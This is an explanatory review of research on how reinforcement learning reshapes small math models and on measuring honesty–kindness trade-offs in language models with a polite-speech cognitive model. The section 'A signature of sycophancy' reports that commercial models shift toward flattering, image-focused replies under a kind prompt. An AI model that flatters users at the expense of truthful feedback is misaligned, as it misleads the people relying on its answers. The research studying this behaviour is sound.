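| Datasets in pretraining | MATH-500, pass@1 | AIME 1983–2024, pass@64 |
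|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% → 9.6% | 4.7% → 7.1% |
| TinyGSM, 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% → 12.6% | 0% → 0% |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% → 43.6% | 26.4% → 37.4% |
| All three | 33.4% → 43.8% | 25.1% → 38.2% |
| OpenMathInstruct2, MMQA | 34.6% → 44.4% | 26.6% → 36.6% |

The differences between rows are much larger than the gains from RL. The strongest models had all been trained on OpenMathInstruct2, which contains synthetic problems modelled on those in MATH, the dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn. RL on grade-school questions then added about ten points. RL on MATH's training questions added less, raising the three-dataset model only to 39.2%, though the researchers lacked the resources to retune the settings for it.

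The models improved little on recent AIME questions. The three-dataset model went from 0% to 2.2% on the 2022–2024 exams, or from none to two of 90 problems. Pass@64 rose for every mixture on these exams, but the starting scores are unreliable. Zhao and colleagues report a starting pass@64 of 0% in one table and 10% in another for the model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2. The gains on the full 1983–2024 set were measured on many more questions, but some of the older ones may overlap with MATH.

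The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to classify the MATH-500 mistakes that RL had corrected. Most were misread questions or faulty logic, and arithmetic errors were less common. This suggests that RL improved more than the formatting of the models' answers, though a language model's labels are not strong evidence.

### Changing only the first 32 tokens

If RL works largely by selecting a way of answering, changing only the beginning of each answer should bring much of the benefit. An answer that opens with "Step 1" will probably continue as step-by-step prose, and one that opens by defining a function will probably continue as code. *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces Prefix-RL, a method based on this idea. Zhao is the second of the paper's five authors.

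In Prefix-RL, a small model of about 1 billion parameters reads the question and writes the first 32 tokens of the answer. A much larger model writes the rest. PPO then updates the small model according to whether the final answer is correct, and the large model's parameters never change. Accuracy rose on all four mathematical tests for both of these large models:

| Large model | MATH-500 | AIME | AMC23 | Minerva |
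|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 67.4% → 74.4% | 23.0% → 25.8% | 40.3% → 50.0% | 19.1% → 22.4% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 62.0% → 67.8% | 32.8% → 49.1% | 45.0% → 46.2% | 29.0% → 34.6% |

Nothing in the large models changed, so they must already have been able to finish these extra solutions. But 32 tokens are enough to name a method as well as set a format, so the small model may sometimes supply the first idea.

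Full RL still seems to do better than Prefix-RL. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, Prefix-RL achieves about 7 of the 10 points that full RL gains, according to Papernotes' machine-written summary of the paper, which is a weak source for an exact fraction. In the abstract, Rocha Filho and colleagues conclude more cautiously that "at least some of the gains" from RL come from favouring a better strategy.

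They also tried using the same opening for every question. They chose it by grouping sampled openings and keeping the one that earned the most reward in training. Papernotes lists a gain of 15.2 points for the Llama model on AIME, nearly as much as with Prefix-RL, but a loss of 8 points for the Qwen model on MATH-500. If those figures are right, Llama mostly needed an opening that started it working step by step, while the best opening for Qwen depended on the question.

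Prefix-RL cuts training computation by a factor of about 3,000, because the small model has far fewer parameters and learns from only 32 tokens per answer. The hardware saving is smaller because the large model still has to complete every practice answer. Rocha Filho and colleagues needed 8 processors instead of 32 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The conference slides for "Echo Chamber" summarise it as showing that RL concentrates on a style that "already had the highest accuracy". This was usually true of the 150-million-parameter models, but not of the one with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in its training data, or of the larger model that switched to prose.

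### Does RL create new abilities?

People often read "Echo Chamber" as support for the broader claim that RL with verifiable rewards only brings out what a model can already do. The main evidence for that claim comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared existing models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had only one or a few tries per problem. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 tries.

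A model with enough tries will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one answer contained valid reasoning. The RL-trained model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. Lucky guesses can't explain much of the base model's success on these questions. They matter even less in programming, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

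ProRL (2025), from NVIDIA, provides evidence for the opposite view. Its researchers ran RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and included unfamiliar kinds of reasoning task. On some tasks, the base model failed however many answers they sampled, while the trained model succeeded every time. Going from no observed successes to a 100% success rate is a far bigger change than a switch of format, although no finite sample can prove that the base model's chance of success was exactly zero. The result suggests that studies of shorter training may miss part of what RL can do.

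Chess allows researchers to study this process closely because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then trained the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally applied RL, using GRPO, on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move that initially had a probability below 5% into the model's top three.

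RL could not do this through simple sharpening alone, which raises every move's probability to some power and rescales the results. That makes likely moves likelier but keeps all the moves in the same order. Shen and colleagues tested this formula and found that it fitted only moderately well, and that the amount of sharpening varied greatly between positions.

RL also reinforced wrong moves on the hard puzzles. This helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models, and sometimes fell slightly, while pass@1 kept rising. The chess results therefore show the same pattern of scores that Yue and colleagues found, but point to a different mechanism.

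Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If a model makes a certain move 4% of the time, it has a more than 99% chance of making it at least once in 128 tries, so by the pass@k standard it can already make that move. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would take about 16,000 tries on average. An ability that rare is useless in practice, so making it reliable is a real gain even if the model could already make each move.

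Another method, PrefixRL, uses such rare successes. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), researchers sampled correct solutions from a base model and used their beginnings as starting points for RL on hard problems. The trained models then did better even without being given these beginnings. On three competition-level tests, their pass@k was more than 10 percentage points above that of models trained with other RL methods, for *k* up to 64. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found therefore depends partly on how people run RL.

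How much a model gains from RL also seems to depend on its pretraining. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), general-purpose Qwen and Llama models stopped improving at chess puzzles under RL, probably because their pretraining data included too little chess. Training them first on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 made their explanations fuller but did not raise the level of performance they reached. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that their own models improved faster under RL the more games they had already been trained on.

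RL therefore seems able to do more than select among things a model already does. There is good evidence, though, that over a short run on familiar problems, most of the gain comes from making existing behaviour more frequent. "Echo Chamber" supports this, but its rise in pass@64 on AIME doesn't fit the idea that RL only narrows the range of a model's outputs. The rise can't all come from switching from code to prose, because the model pretrained without TinyGSM or OpenMathInstruct1 also improved by ten points.

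### From small models to frontier systems

Small models are good for establishing causes. Zhao and colleagues could double one dataset, keep the rest of the training recipe the same and observe RL converge on a different format. Only Qwen's developers could do this with a Qwen model. A similar effect could easily go unnoticed in a large commercial model. Zhao's later work on value trade-offs also finds that the base model has a lasting influence.

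The experiments cannot be used to predict which behaviour RL will amplify in a frontier system, since the favoured format changed even between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The tasks were also narrow, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens and a single number to check, whereas frontier models reason at much greater length and use tools. The three datasets were derived partly from GSM8K's training questions, so the models had already trained on problems similar to those used in RL. This overlap makes formats easy to trace but leaves less for the models to learn during RL.

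The best split of computing power between pretraining and RL may also shift with scale. In the chess experiments, it was best to spend nearly all of a small computing budget on pretraining. As the budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. Shen and colleagues have not tested this split in language. They did pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, and the versions with more pretraining again reached higher scores and improved faster under RL.

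## Measuring value trade-offs in language models

The mathematical questions in "Echo Chamber" each had one correct answer, but everyday questions often don't, because a good reply has to serve conflicting aims. When a friend asks how their bad cake tasted, you can't spare their feelings without misleading them. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how language models handle this conflict and how post-training changes the balance in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. Sonia Murthy, also a Kempner graduate fellow, is the first of seven authors and Zhao is the second. They first posted the paper in June 2025 as *Inside you are many wolves*, and it appeared at ICLR in 2026.

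*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, a psychology paper by Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), introduced a mathematical model of why people say "it wasn't terrible" about something they thought was bad. Murthy and Zhao's group fitted the same model to AI systems' replies.

### The polite-speech model

In the task, a speaker who knows about baking tastes a cake and privately gives it one to five stars. The baker asks how it tasted. The language model picks the speaker's reply from eight options, which combine "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Other scenes replace the cake with a poem, a presentation or some other creation.

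Yoon and colleagues assume that the speaker has three goals: to let the baker know the true rating, to make the baker feel good, and to appear to hold a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The utility of a reply *u* is a weighted sum of the three:

*U*(*u*) = *ω*_inf × ln *P*(*s*|*u*) + *ω*_soc × *E*(stars|*u*) + *ω*_pre × ln *P*(*φ*|*u*)

*P*(*s*|*u*) is the probability the baker gives to the true rating *s* after hearing the reply *u*. *E*(stars|*u*) is the number of stars the baker expects after hearing it, which stands in for how good the baker feels. *P*(*φ*|*u*) is the probability the baker gives to the balance *φ* that the speaker wants to project, where 1 means caring only about informing and 0 means caring only about kindness. The three weights add up to 1. The chance of choosing a reply is proportional to exp(*αU*), so a larger *α* means the speaker picks the best reply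 more consistently.

The last term assumes that the baker thinks about the speaker's motives. "Amazing" might mean that the cake is excellent or that the speaker is being generous, while "terrible" makes it fairly clear that the cake is bad and the speaker isn't being generous. "Not terrible" is literally untrue of a one-star cake, but it is vague enough that the baker can suspect the truth and see that the speaker was trying to be kind.

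This example of one choice uses invented numbers. The cake deserves one star, and only three replies are available. The weights are 0.4 for informing, 0.1 for kindness and 0.5 for presentation, and *α* is 4.

| Reply | Baker's probability of one star | Stars the baker expects | Baker's probability of the intended balance | Utility | Chance of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −1.12 | 13% |
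| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −0.65 | 87% |
| "It was amazing" | 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.1 | −2.27 | Under 1% |

The utility of "terrible", for instance, is 0.4 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.5 × ln 0.1. If the weight on informing rises to 0.8 and the other two weights are 0.1 each, the reply is "terrible" 96% of the time. If kindness has the 0.8 weight instead, the reply is "amazing" 99% of the time.

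Different weights lead to different replies, so researchers can infer the weights from the replies. Murthy and colleagues recorded how often each system chose each reply at each rating, over 13 scenes and ten combinations of names. They also asked separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether "not bad" fits a two-star cake, to estimate how each system uses the words. They then treated all combinations of weights as equally likely initially and used Bayesian inference to find the ones that made the recorded replies most probable.

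On replies not used in the fitting, the inferred weights gave an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for weights drawn at random, which is a fairly easy baseline to beat. Yoon and colleagues compared their full model with six simpler versions that lacked one or two of the goals. The full model explained the human choices at least 50,000 times better than the next best, even after a penalty for complexity. A similar comparison for language models would show whether all three goals are also needed to explain their replies.

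### Reasoning in commercial models

Murthy and colleagues tested models from three companies at three reasoning budgets, which limit how much reasoning text a model can generate before answering. Newer models have superseded all the ones they tested.

| Company | No reasoning | Low and medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
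| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | o4-mini |

Without any instruction about goals, the reasoning models leaned further towards appearing informative. Their *φ*, which ranges from 0 to 1, was higher by 0.23 at low effort and by 0.21 at medium effort. Anthropic's reasoning model put more weight on informing and less on kindness than its counterpart. OpenAI's also put more weight on informing, but the change in its weight on kindness was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Google's models showed no significant difference in any of the three weights.

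The models in the "no reasoning" column differ from their reasoning counterparts in training as well as in whether they reason, so the comparison can't quite show that reasoning itself makes a system blunter. (One passage of the paper names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Anthropic's non-reasoning model, but the list of models and the results both give 3.5.) Low and medium effort are settings of the same model, and the difference in *φ* between them was not significant. A little reasoning could be enough to make a model blunter, or the effect could come from how companies train reasoning models.

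Researchers who switched reasoning on and off in the same model did find changes, though on other measures. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, found that step-by-step reasoning moved models towards helpfulness and away from honesty. "Helpful" there means useful to the listener, as when someone rounds the time, and has little to do with sparing feelings, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that reasoning shifted models' profiles on a standard set of ten human values, with the largest increases in hedonism and achievement.

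### Prompts and the human baseline

The researchers also told the systems to be informative, to be kind or to be both. For comparison they used the weights that Yoon and colleagues had inferred from 202 people in the United States, who received similar instructions:

| Goal given to people | Informing | Kindness | Presentation | Projected balance *φ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
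| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Whatever their instructions, people kept a large weight on how they came across, and their *φ* moved by only 0.13. The AI systems' *φ* and weights moved in sensible directions but much further. Under the informative prompt, *φ* and the weight on informing rose sharply. Under the kind prompt, both fell and the weight on how they came across rose. The prompt for both goals gave a more even *φ* than the default, which favoured information. In their plain-language account, *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025) take this as a sign that a prompt can easily make a model drop one value for another.

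Some of the gap between people and AI systems probably comes from the wording. Yoon and colleagues asked people what a speaker would say if they wanted to make the listener feel good "but not necessarily give informative feedback". The instruction to the AI systems was stronger. They had to make someone feel good "rather than give informative feedback", and this appeared both in the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) and in the question. The scales also differed. People saw ratings of zero to three hearts, and because the kindness term counts hearts or stars, a given weight has more effect on a longer scale.

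Another cause may be that language models vary their answers less than people do. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), Haoran Zhao, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hawkins gave the same task to a different set of models. In each situation, people spread their choices over several replies, while the models mostly chose the same one. This lack of variation would tend to push fitted weights to extremes.

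Prompts also seem less effective in richer conflicts. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu et al. (2026) put detailed rankings of values into system prompts, which improved the match between models' behaviour and the target ranking by 14%. They call this moderate success.

### A signature of sycophancy

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) says a popular definition of sycophancy is the tendency to give responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Murthy and colleagues proposed that sycophancy would appear in the polite-speech model as a low *φ* and a high weight on presentation, with low weights on both informing and kindness. Such a speaker tries to seem kind but gives little weight to the baker's knowledge or feelings.

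All three companies' models moved to this pattern under the kind prompt. The sharpest change came between no reasoning and low reasoning, and no other prompt showed such strong reinforcement. If the pattern holds up, researchers could use it to distinguish two systems that flatter equally often for different reasons, which they can't do by counting flattering answers.

The prompt asked for flattery, so the experiment shows what the weights look like when a system obeys, but not that they can detect sycophancy nobody requested. The low weight on kindness is also odd in systems told to make someone feel good, since people given that goal had their highest weight on kindness, 0.31. The fitting method may explain this. A speaker who wants the baker to feel good and one who wants to look kind will both call a one-star cake "amazing", so only their less common replies distinguish them, and systems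 that nearly always give the same reply produce few of those.

Murthy and colleagues suggest testing the pattern on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic. Independent measures could also help, though they count different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that count agreement with false claims, support for political views, or approval of what users did in personal conflicts. ELEPHANT, a test described in *Sweet Talkers* (2026), comes closest to the polite-speech model because it scores how much a system protects a user's self-image.

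### Following the weights through post-training

Companies don't release the intermediate stages of their commercial models, so Murthy and colleagues trained open ones themselves. They used all eight combinations of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The base models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both already trained to follow instructions. UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, rewards truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human judgements and puts more emphasis on harmlessness.

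One of the training methods was PPO, with rewards from a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model and no newly written answers. It learns from pairs in which someone has already marked one answer, *y*⁺, as better than another, *y*⁻, by minimising

−log *σ*(*β*[log(*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻))])

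Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, *π*₀ is the probability before DPO began, and *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two ratios are equal, so *σ* gives 0.5, which favors neither answer. If training makes the better answer ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely, then with *β* = 0.1, the value used in this study, *σ* rises to 0.61 and the loss falls.

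The researchers trained each model for one epoch on the preferred answers alone, then for one epoch with DPO or PPO. During this second stage, they gave it the politeness task at regular intervals. All four quantities (the three weights and *φ*) changed most in the first quarter of the stage. This resembles the early switch to one format in "Echo Chamber", although the rewards here are based on preferences rather than correct answers.

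As one would expect, UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informing, and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on kindness, most clearly with DPO. But the difference between the base models remained. With every dataset and method, Qwen ended with more weight on informing and less on presentation than Llama, and generally less on kindness.

PPO brought *φ* to about 0.7 in all four of its combinations, while under DPO Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed more balanced. So the base model's influence lasted in the weights, but its influence on the projected balance depended on the training method. The study may understate the difference between PPO and DPO, because PPO's reward model had learned from parts of the same two datasets.

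Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting difference to the base model and its pretraining data. But they tested only two base models, both already instruction-tuned, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the later tuning. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Among the ten reward models they examined, those built on Llama favoured words related to "agency" (roughly, achievement and control), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to "communion" (warmth towards others). The researchers traced these differences back to the pretrained models, and found them again in reward models they trained themselves on the same data. They used a different measure and a different pair of model families from Murthy and colleagues, but their results make the pretraining explanation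 more plausible.

### How far the weights can be trusted

The eight fixed replies make the mathematics possible, but they are also the most obvious weakness. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and models write their own feedback, 42% of the 1,248 replies judged the work with an adjective, as the task assumes. Only 35 replies, under 3%, used a negation such as "wasn't terrible". Models often paired a compliment with a suggestion, which can be both kind and informative but has no equivalent among the eight options. Murthy and colleagues tried to extend their method to free text, but the smaller models couldn't produce a set of alternative replies that covered the full range of ratings.

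All the scenes also involve one person judging another's creation, so how a system balances the goals there may not predict much about how it would deliver a medical diagnosis or respond to a user's political opinion. Yoon and colleagues chose the three goals to explain human behavior, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might describe language models better. In that case, the fit would still return three weights, but they would be harder to interpret.

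Even a good fit describes only which replies a system chooses, not whether it calculates anything like these utilities or cares about honesty or kindness. A model could reproduce the human pattern by imitating polite conversations in its training data, without representing the baker's feelings. To find out, researchers would have to look for the three quantities in the network's internal activity and check that altering them changes the replies. Murthy and Qian list work on internal mechanisms among their next steps, along with a cognitive model of loopholes, where someone follows the literal wording of a request but not its intent.
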